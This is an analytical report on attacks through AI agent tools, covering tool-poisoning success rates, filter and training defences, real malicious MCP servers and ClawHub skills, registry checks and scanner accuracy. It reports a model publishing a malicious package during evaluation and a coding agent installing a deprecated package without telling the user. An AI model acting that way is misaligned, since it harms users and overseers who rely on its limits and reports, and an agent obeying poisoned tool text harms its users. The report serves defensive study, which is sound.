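Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often more vulnerable to tool poisoning, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, where switching on reasoning raised the attack's success rate by between 22 and 35 percentage points at all four sizes. The evidence on size is weaker, since the rates with reasoning on did not rise steadily from the smallest model to the largest (41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%). Part of the effect may be competence, since a weak model can fail to carry out an attack that takes several steps.

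Results from 2026 don't show that newer models are consistently safer. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, the newest Claude models all obeyed malicious tools less than 2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate for Mistral's models rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor.

The ranking of models within one family can reverse between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for attacks hidden in outside content. These attacks succeeded most often against Sol, the most capable version, at 3.77%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. On the Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's system card, Sol was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 20.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

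*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes between kinds of attack on WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. For attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, average success in one condition fell from 35% on older models such as GPT-4o to 17% on newer ones such as GPT-5.4, but in another condition it stayed at 36%. Attacks that exploited the way WebMCP registers tools still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, and a better model does little to stop them because the weakness is in the protocol.

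Capability seems to determine whether a model can carry out an attack, and training strongly influences whether it does. Shaikh and Montaruli also think developers' investment in safety training best explains the differences, although they didn't measure that investment. Their attacks come from published work, so some models may have trained on similar attacks.

### What filters, rewriting and training change

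A host can filter tool definitions before the model reads them, check tool results as they arrive, or block dangerous calls before they reach the tool. Developers can also train the model to resist malicious instructions. The table shows the measured effects of these defenses. Anthropic's rates are per attempt, with extended thinking on.

| Defence | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern check on tool definitions | Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios | 0 rejected | 20 rejected |
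| Filter on tool results | Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Filter on tool results | Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Filters on results and on calls | Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Filters on results and on calls | Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% |

The pattern check looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It missed the 25 scenarios that put the hostile text outside the description or phrased it differently, for example as a policy statement or in another language. This gap is serious because instructions in Chinese or German disguised as compliance rules succeeded 66.0% of the time. The check also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), six of which contained only an instruction to use a related tool instead.

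Those false alarms suggest a drawback of sanitising tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues propose removing suspicious commands, but they did not test the idea. A host that removed every command would also remove honest advice about which tool to use, and the model might then choose badly.

Anthropic's filters did better, especially in combination. One checks tool results for injected instructions, and the other, a classifier, blocks dangerous calls, so an attack has to get past both. The first doesn't always help much alone. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, it lowered the rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%. Anthropic's results for these attacks don't include how many legitimate actions the filters blocked, so it's unclear how much they interfere with normal use.

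Another approach is to tell the model to treat text from tools only as data. As with skills, this is awkward for tool definitions, because the model has to follow them to some extent to use the tool. *Weighing the Envelope* (Singh and Mittal, 2026) found that the same prompt-based defence could help one model and harm another. A developer who changes models would therefore need to test such a defence again. After a comparison with neutral text of equal length, the paper attributed 73% to 86% of the effect to the added text's content, not its structure.

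OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On OpenAI's own tests of attacks in outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so their attacks may resemble the ones Astra trained on. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a proportionally smaller but more convincing improvement.

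Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because Astra and Sol are different models and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on. The 8.5% also can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the two companies used different sets of attacks and Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards. OpenAI writes that its method preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but gives no figure for this alongside the results.

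### Why a low rate still matters

If each hostile tool result has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, this is 18% for 100 hostile results and 86% for 1,000. At the 3.1% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 96% for 100.

Most tool results are harmless, so *n* is much smaller than the number of calls. If a company's agents make 50,000 calls a day and one result in a thousand contains an attack, they meet 50 attacks a day. At a success rate of 0.2%, one attack would succeed every ten days on average. Even a perfect test score does not rule out a rate this high. Anthropic's combined filters stopped all 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on, but if the attempts were independent, a true rate of about 0.2% would still produce that result about one time in thirteen.

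In practice, attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some tasks are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts on a hard one add little.

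The expected number of successes is still *n* times *p* whether or not the attempts are independent, but dependence changes their timing. The company in the example might go months without an incident and then have several in a day, when someone finds a text that works and puts it on many web pages.

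## What abuse has been found in real use?

Attackers have offered malicious MCP servers and agent skills to real users since at least September 2025. In most known cases, the harm came from ordinary malicious code or a fake download. Tool poisoning, which researchers have often tested, is rare among these cases.

Reports about unsafe tools often mix three kinds of evidence: abuse, vulnerabilities and demonstrations. Abuse means that somebody offered a harmful tool to real users or used one against them, and it is the only one of the three that shows what attackers choose to do. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack can work by carrying it out themselves, usually on their own machines and accounts.

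### A mail server that copied its users' messages

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. It kept the code for an official MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published that server on the npm package registry. On 15 September 2025, somebody else published a copy of Postmark's code there as `postmark-mcp`. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added a line that blind-copied the user's emails to an outside address. The security company Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

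Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of the last version, 1.0.18. The outside address is hard-coded, the tool's input schema has no field for blind copies, and the tool result named only the correct recipient, so the outside address never appeared in the model's input or output. An approval dialog could have shown only the correct recipient.

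In the code that Snyk published, the server copies ordinary emails but not those built from templates, although Koi writes that it copied every email. Ordinary emails and their attachments could still contain invoices, internal memos or passwords.

Nobody has published a count of victims. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, assuming that a fifth were in active use, estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Koi calls these figures a guess. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package had 1,643 downloads in total. That total includes the harmless early versions. The two download figures are compatible because the package existed for only about ten days, although a weekly figure suggests a much longer history.

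According to Snyk's dates, the publisher released all 15 good versions of the package within about two days. A high version number was therefore little evidence of how long anyone had relied on the package, though Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust earned over those versions.

Koi says its software flagged the change in version 1.0.16. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, and it was gone by 25 September, about eight days after the harmful release, but installed copies kept running. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, confirms that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

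npm accepted the package under Postmark's name without Postmark's involvement. A company that allowed only packages listed in Postmark's own documentation would have been safe. Pinning would have protected only those users who had recorded one of the harmless versions. Snyk advises blocking traffic to the attacker's domain, but the server handed each message to Postmark's mail service, which delivered the copies. A block on the user's own network probably wouldn't have stopped them. A token limited to sending mail wouldn't have helped either, because the malicious version needed no other permission.

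### Hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people connect to their email, messages and calendars. Its users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub. Secure Blink (2026) dates the first malicious uploads to 27–29 January 2026, when at least 14 appeared. By 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub.

Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub on 1 and 2 February, less than a week after the first uploads. The researcher Oren Yomtov worked on the audit with an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

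Most of these skills looked like useful add-ons, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser. Their instructions told the user to install another program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a script into the command line. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

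A few skills were harder to recognize as malicious. Two contained a working search function for a betting site, but a line in the middle of the code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone searched. Another looked like a weather tool but sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep credentials, to an outside web address.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill on ClawHub required only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so a user who chose the most popular skill could end up with a malicious one. After Koi's report, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills.

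macOS had its own check in place. The malware carried no Apple developer certificate, but the script removed the mark that makes macOS inspect a downloaded program before running it. A sandbox around the agent would have helped if the agent had run the script itself. It would have done nothing for a user who pasted the script into an ordinary terminal, as the instructions asked.

A ban on skills that require an outside download would have blocked most of the campaign. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing detectors, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 of which (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. Such a ban would also exclude legitimate skills that need other software. The attackers soon bypassed checks on skills by using the comments under popular ones. PolySwarm, a security company, reports that these comments posed as troubleshooting advice and led readers to the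 same malware.

Researchers agree that the campaign happened but disagree widely about its size. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports that two other security companies, Bitdefender and Trend Micro, separately reported malicious skills on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives a count from a second security team, which linked the skills to twelve publisher accounts. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a later copy of the marketplace.

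| Count | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Skills on ClawHub | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1–2 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Second team, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | 5 February | at least 1,184 | – | – |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |

Bitdefender's figure was about 17% of the skills it analysed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) quotes a Cisco figure of over 800 skills, or roughly 20% of the registry. Koi's count was almost the same as Cisco's, but its percentage was less than half as large because Koi divided by a larger total.

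Counts also depend on the method used. *Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of threats from agent skills, lists 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand. They counted renamed copies separately, didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, and expected the number to be out of date by publication. The fall from 11.9% to 0.9% may partly reflect removals, but the marketplace also grew more than twentyfold, and the researchers in April used a different method to confirm cases.

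On 15 July, ClawHub's public records still identified only 23 of the 627 skills from April, all labelled malicious or suspicious. Removal seems to have worked for most of the known ones. None of these counts measures how many people installed a skill and lost data.

### A health-data server with invented contributors

The ClawHub attackers relied on volume, but another group spent months making a single malicious MCP server look legitimate. The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) describes this campaign, which the security company Straiker reported in February 2026. The attackers copied a legitimate server that gives assistants access to health data from the Oura ring, a wearable sensor.

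The attackers created at least five fake GitHub accounts and used them to copy the project, so that it seemed to have a community. They published the malicious version from another account, listing the fake accounts as contributors and leaving out the original author. They then submitted this version to MCP Market, a registry, where a search for Oura returned it alongside harmless servers.

A user who downloaded and started the server got StealC, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. On a developer's computer it could also have reached the keys to company systems. The Hacker News article gives no number of victims. MCP Market still listed the server when the article was published.

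The attackers in this case had faked the evidence that users could check. Contributor lists and copies of a project are easy to fake. A link from the original author would have been stronger evidence, and a registry that required one would probably have kept the server out. Running the server in a sandbox could also have limited the theft, provided the sandbox held no passwords or keys.

### When the attacker controls a real publisher's account

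Checking the publisher's name doesn't help much if an attacker has taken over the account. In 2026 a family of malware called Shai-Hulud spread through hijacked accounts. It is a worm, meaning it copies itself from one victim to the next. It steals credentials from an infected computer, including the tokens developers use to publish packages, and uses them to release infected versions of other packages.

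Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) reports that one wave of the worm hit more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the public library of Python code, on 11 May. The worm also added commands to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and to Visual Studio Code so that it would survive a restart. An infected package could therefore make AI tools on the same machine part of the attack, even if the package itself wasn't an AI tool.

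A variant called Hades reached PyPI in June. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026), the attackers released infected versions of six packages in under a minute on 8 June. The company says it quarantined all six within 30 minutes. SecurityWeek counts at least 29 packages in that wave.

According to SC Media, the packages hijacked by the worm were tools for biological research, while the attackers had created the MCP-themed packages themselves. Accounts that describe the worm as hitting MCP packages could therefore be misread as saying that it took over real MCP servers. Corgea (2026), a security company, lists names such as `openai-mcp` and `langchain-core-mcp`, chosen to resemble well-known AI software. Anyone who installed one of these packages exposed whatever credentials the Python program could reach, including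 those for GitHub, cloud services and AI tools. These reports give the number of packages but not the number of affected users.

The hijacked and the imitation packages need different checks. A check on the publisher could have exposed the imitations, but the hijacked releases came from accounts with valid tokens. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers pushed versions to PyPI that had no matching release on GitHub, so a client that compared the two could have refused them. Waiting a few days before installing any new version would probably also have worked against releases that researchers identified within the hour.

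SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes another case, in which an attacker hijacked a genuine agent tool, an OpenClaw plugin that gives the agent long-term memory. The attacker published three malicious versions through an account that had previously released legitimate ones. The added program ran when OpenClaw started and again when the plugin looked up a memory for a user's prompt. It stole credentials and exposed the prompts.

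The security company Socket noticed that these releases lacked the usual record of the source code they came from, which suggested that the attacker had bypassed the project's normal build process. Users who had pinned version 0.1.20 or earlier were safe from the hijacked plugin releases. But pinning the top package isn't always enough. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks.

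### A malicious package published by a model

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, while under evaluation, had published a malicious package on PyPI that then ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes this and related incidents to misconfigured tests, in which Claude models broke into three real organisations.

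The limits around the test should have kept the model away from outside systems, but they failed. That the publisher was a model made little practical difference to the people who ran the package, because a publishing account doesn't show who or what is operating it. This case also has a count of the systems that ran the code, whereas other reports give only the number of downloads or packages.

### Flaws that nobody is known to have exploited

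The flaw in mcp-remote and the disputed startup commands are both vulnerabilities, which don't by themselves show that anyone has suffered harm. But a flaw in a popular server can put more people at risk than a malicious package with a few hundred users.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that Glow Labs, a security research group, found four serious flaws in old Anthropic example servers that their maintainers no longer update. The worst flaw is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent start any program on the computer instead of the browser. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025, so they will not fix it.

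These servers remain in use partly because coding agents recommend them. Glow Labs read records of sessions in which an agent had suggested or installed an outdated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have supplied the name from its training data, while in the others the user had asked for the old package. Because the sample includes only sessions with an outdated server, the figure doesn't measure how often agents suggest or install one. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that its maintainers had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

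The developer had approved web browsing, but the host treated that approval as also covering the command that starts other programs. A host could refuse outdated servers, but each host would have to add this check separately. The packages have too many users to be removed under npm's rules. One of them had 185,239 downloads in a week.

The outdated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times in total since July 2025, but nobody has reported an attack through the four flaws. `postmark-mcp` had about one ten-thousandth as many downloads and stole email, so download counts are a poor measure of harm.

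### What demonstrations add

To test whether registries would accept a malicious MCP server, OX Security submitted a proof of concept containing no malware to eleven marketplaces. Nine accepted it, according to Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine. The researchers warned that thousands of developers might install a malicious server before anyone noticed, but the test didn't measure how many would.

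The Oura campaign had already shown that real attackers use this route, and the marketplace test suggests that MCP Market's mistake wasn't exceptional. There is much less evidence that real attackers use tool poisoning. Invariant Labs and others have demonstrated it repeatedly, but none of the main cases of abuse covered here began with a poisoned MCP tool definition. Snyk notes that `postmark-mcp`, for example, had a backdoor in its code rather than a poisoned tool definition.

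Skills are a partial exception, since their text can direct an agent to fetch malware or send out credentials. *MalSkillBench* also includes two skills that rewrite the agent's description of its own identity and goals, but it classifies most of its sample as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. Attackers may prefer code because it runs every time, whereas a model may not follow hostile text. Tool poisoning may also be happening unnoticed, since many security products scan for malicious programs and a poisoned definition may contain none.

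### Why the record is incomplete

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Koi, for instance, promotes its own products at the end of both its reports. These companies have a reason to prefer large numbers and alarming descriptions, as with the estimate of stolen emails. But other researchers could check the main findings. Snyk published the mail server's code, and several companies independently found malicious skills on ClawHub. The existence of these attacks is much better established than the number of victims.

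Known cases also over-represent attacks that are easy to spot. The ClawHavoc skills were nearly identical, and the mail server contained the thief's address in plain text. *MalSkills* (2026) gives some idea of what earlier searches missed. It reports a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries that confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 had not been disclosed before, and they came from three registries that claimed to run security checks.

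A few large campaigns dominate the counts, so a registry's figures can change sharply when one group arrives or leaves. On ClawHub, a single account published 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills in the February count. An attacker who wrote one carefully made skill to target one company would hardly affect these totals, even if the theft were more serious.

Researchers could download and read the malicious packages and skills described here. They can't do this with the code running on a remote MCP server, so the lack of a known case among remote servers is only weak evidence that those servers are safer.

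## What do registries and marketplaces check before they list a tool?

The malicious mail server, the ClawHub skills and the fake Oura server all reached users through public catalogues. Before listing a tool, a catalogue can check who is submitting it, scan its code, or have staff decide whether to include it. The official MCP Registry checks only that the publisher controls the name on the entry, and leaves scanning the code to others.

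### How a server enters the official registry

The MCP Registry opened in September 2025 with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs its own directory of servers. It is still in preview. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* warns that the registry's data may be reset before general release. The project's *Registry Charter*, dated April 2026, lists the first stable version of the registry's interface as an idea with no target date.

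Each entry in the registry is a short file called `server.json`, which points to a package in a public library such as npm or to the web address of a remote server. The registry stores no code. Suppose a developer with the GitHub username `alice` wants to list a weather server that runs on the user's computer.

1. She publishes the package on npm. In its description file she adds a field, `mcpName`, with the name the server will have in the registry: `io.github.alice/weather-server`.
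2. She writes the registry entry. Modelled on the official examples, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather-server",
  "title": "Weather",
  "description": "Get current weather for a location",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packages": [{
    "registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@alice/weather-server",
    "version": "1.0.0",
    "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
  }]
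}
```

3. She logs in to the registry through GitHub. This gives her the right to publish under `io.github.alice/`, her namespace, and under no other person's.
4. She submits the file. The registry looks up the npm package and accepts the entry only if `mcpName` matches the name in `server.json`.

A company would more likely use its web domain. To publish under `com.example/`, the owner of example.com creates a pair of keys and puts the public key in a DNS record (DNS translates domain names into network addresses) or in a file at a fixed address on the website. Only someone who controls the domain could put the key in either place. At login, the publisher signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key.

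According to Model Context Protocol, only the owners of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. Previously, ordinary membership was enough, so any employee who belonged to the company's GitHub organisation could have overwritten its entries.

The last step varies with the type of package. For Python packages, the registry looks for the server's name in the package's README, where it can be in a hidden comment. For container images, it looks for a label. The check is much weaker for MCPB files, which bundle a local server for installation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires only that the file's address contain the letters "mcp" and that the entry include the file's hash. The registry doesn't check the hash, but clients do before they install the file. The hash lets clients detect a later swap of the file, but it doesn't show that the person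 who wrote the entry made the file.

### What a verified name leaves open

The two checks prevent a stranger from publishing under Postmark's domain. They also prevent the stranger from listing Postmark's npm package under their own registry name, because the package would have to contain that name.

The developer of `postmark-mcp` would still have passed these checks, because he controlled his own npm package and could have logged in with his own GitHub account. The entry would then have started with his username instead of Postmark's domain, which a careful user might have noticed. But the title is a separate field, so a marketplace that displays only titles would hide the difference. Model Context Protocol's *terms of service* forbid publishers to imply an affiliation they don't have, but none of the checks described above would detect a misleading title.

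The proof also applies only to the moment of publication. If a company lets its domain lapse and somebody else buys it, the new owner can pass the same check. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that publishers cannot change the details of a version once it is listed, but the code behind a remote server's address can still change.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, largely after someone complains. They don't remove servers with security vulnerabilities, so a server with a known flaw that nobody will fix can stay listed. They leave scanning to package libraries and marketplaces, but npm accepted `postmark-mcp` and MCP Market accepted the Oura server.

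Removal takes effect slowly because the registry is meant to supply marketplaces, which copy its entries perhaps once an hour, rather than hosts. When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it "deleted" but leave the entry readable. According to Model Context Protocol's *registry aggregators*, marketplaces "may prefer" to drop such entries. A marketplace that ignores the mark will keep offering the server.

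GitHub runs a more selective catalogue on top of the official one. Developers first publish in the official registry and then, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, email GitHub's partnerships team to ask for inclusion. Having a person handle requests makes mass submissions like those on ClawHub harder, but any further protection for users depends on what that person checks.

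### A reviewed store: ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it in the ChatGPT plugin store. The rules required encrypted connections, a confirmation step before a plugin changed a user's data, and compliance with OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI also restricted each plugin to its own web domain and said it would remove plugins that changed after approval.

In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, and a few later ones. They read each plugin's description files by hand, listed what data it collected, and installed those that looked risky. They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and six that could take control of the ChatGPT session. Some plugins may appear in more than one group. The researchers counted what plugins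 could do and don't claim that the developers meant harm.

Some of the problems were easy to spot. ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote computers, asked users to type their passwords or private keys into the chat. Two other plugins, Upskillr and Scraper, each appeared twice in the store with the same code but different developers. The second Upskillr didn't respond when the researchers tried it, so they couldn't tell whether it was an attack. Another plugin exported conversations as PDF files and, in the researchers' test, received a user's login details along with the rest of the text.

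OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may be true, but the researchers were also concerned about the platform's users. At least one plugin developer told the researchers that it had already reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI hadn't fixed it.

Most of these plugins did what they claimed. A plugin that manages servers needs some access to them, and a reviewer with a list of formal rules has no obvious reason to reject it. Long before MCP, the plugin format also had separate descriptions for the user and the model, so users didn't see the text that steered the model. A reviewer would have had to read both descriptions and ask whether the plugin needed everything it requested.

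### Open marketplaces

Most MCP marketplaces let anyone submit a server. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports that Smithery, MCP.so and Glama all accepted a test server containing malicious code without a warning, and that Glama labelled it "safe to use". OX Security later submitted a trial entry to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it. According to Xakep, some of those nine have hundreds of thousands of visitors a month.

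OX Security's entry contained no malware, so a marketplace with a good malware scanner might correctly have let it through. The result is better evidence that the sites don't investigate who submits a server or why. The earlier test was smaller, but it showed three sites failing to recognise hostile code, one of them after an apparent check. OX Security has a commercial interest in its findings because it sells security products, but the other group's findings are consistent with them.

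### What the ecosystem surveys counted

Counts of MCP servers vary widely between surveys. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings from six registries in the summer of 2025, before the official registry opened. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) merged duplicates and removed invalid entries, leaving a total of 8,060, as reported in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed only about 640 active servers on the internet, but cited an outside estimate of over 21,000 addresses. Percentages from different surveys therefore can't be compared directly.

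Most marketplaces hold only links, and 99% of those links lead to GitHub. Li and Gao followed them and found 1,379 that no longer worked. In 212 of these cases, the owner had deleted the GitHub account and anyone could register its name again. An attacker who did so and uploaded a server at the old address would take over the listing, and the marketplace's page would not show the change. Another 304 servers were open to a similar takeover because their owners had renamed their accounts. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens that people had pasted into their public setup examples. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used them to edit the owners' servers.

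They then ran their own analysis tool on the servers listed in four of the registries. It found 833 servers with exploitable flaws but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. The second number fits the record of real incidents, in which tool poisoning is rare, but it would also be low if the analysis tool missed most poisoned descriptions.

The earlier figure, that 7.2% of open-source servers have general vulnerabilities, comes from Hasan and colleagues (2025). They relied mostly on static analysis, which inspects code without running it. According to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), only 583 of their 1,899 projects were left after a filter for at least ten GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The code had about as many maintenance problems as other open-source software. The sample leaves out closed-source and remote servers.

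Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to examine remote servers from outside. He contacted 179 addresses from the official registry and Smithery, and 76 accepted a connection. Of these, 63 required a login before they would show their tools and six failed in other ways. That left seven, and a scanner found nothing wrong with any of them. Seven servers are far too few to say how common poisoned definitions are. The study does show that a login requirement, which is good security practice, also keeps outside scanners from reading a server's tool definitions. (Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, which can't be right for a registry that opened in September.)

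OX Security published a larger survey in October 2026. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by one of its researchers, reports that 15,465 listings from five registries came down to 5,095 different hostnames. Of these, 2.3% no longer led to a server, including six on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would start receiving requests from every agent still set up to use the server. This is the survey's most worrying result, even though it involves only six hostnames, and it is the same problem Li and Gao described with GitHub accounts.

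The other figures are less informative. OX Security found that 15.6% of hostnames pointed to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it isn't a flaw in the server. The location may not even show where the data ends up, because the address may belong to a relay. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 reachable servers had addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other sites. OX Security's claim that the marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review" rests more on its submission test than on these counts. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, describes the weaknesses it found as mundane and treats how often servers change as the bigger concern.

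### How scanners work

Since almost no marketplace can afford to have people read every submission, scanners do most of the checking. They use several methods, often together.

The simplest scanners compare files with known malware. Others search for suspicious patterns in the code or the tool definitions, such as a reference to a file of private keys. A language model can also review the submission, which helps detect plain-language instructions that match no fixed pattern. Some scanners run the program in a sandbox and monitor what it does.

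Each method has limits. A scanner that reads only the tool list can't see what the code does and may flag legitimate tools. In a comparison on 260 MCP servers, *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traced one Cisco product's false alarms to a model that classified tools by their descriptions and labelled legitimately powerful ones unsafe. The static part of another scanner, tested in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), caught both deliberately vulnerable Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, because it couldn't properly analyse JavaScript. Two scanners in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) missed a malicious skill because its README file was too long for them to process, a limit an attacker could exploit by padding a file.

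A scanner's accuracy has two measures, its detection rate (the share of malicious items it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags). Most published measurements are for agent skills. *MalSkillBench* tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) took its test skills from different sources than the skills used to train its own detector. For MCP servers, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on recorded agent sessions, some with tampered servers.

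| Scanner | Test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco skill scanner, with a model | *MalSkillBench* | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Snyk | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Cisco skill scanner, with a model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco skill scanner, without a model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
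| Cisco skill scanner, local checks | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Cisco MCP scanner, patterns only | *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence* | 15.9% | 16.3% |

No scanner in the table combines a high detection rate with few false alarms. Some flag only clear signs of malware, so they miss many malicious skills, such as those with a fake prerequisite that looks like an ordinary installation instruction. More sensitive scanners catch these instructions but also flag many legitimate ones. The scanner in the last row flagged sessions with harmful servers no more often than harmless sessions. It read only the tool definitions, and many of the attacks were in the code or used rephrased instructions.

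Detection rates for Cisco's skill scanner range from 2.5% to 92.7%, depending on its settings and the test. Changing the underlying model can matter as much. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tested one scanner with three models, and its detection rates on one set of skills were 72.6%, 47.4% and 9.5%. A marketplace's "scanned" label therefore gives users very little information unless the marketplace also names the scanner, its settings and its model.

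Scanners also disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. A marketplace could therefore block about a fifth of its catalogue or almost none of it, depending on how many scanners must flag a skill before it is blocked.

### Why most flags can be false

Because malicious tools are a small minority, even a good scanner's alarms are unreliable. Suppose 1% of a marketplace's 10,000 servers are malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 malicious servers and 495 harmless ones. All these rates are invented, and the scanner's are better than any in the table.

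| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged servers, about 15%, are malicious. Most flags are false alarms because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 99 times as many servers as the detection rate does. A 1% share of malicious servers is realistic for at least one marketplace, since 0.9% of the skills on ClawHub were confirmed as malicious in the April count.

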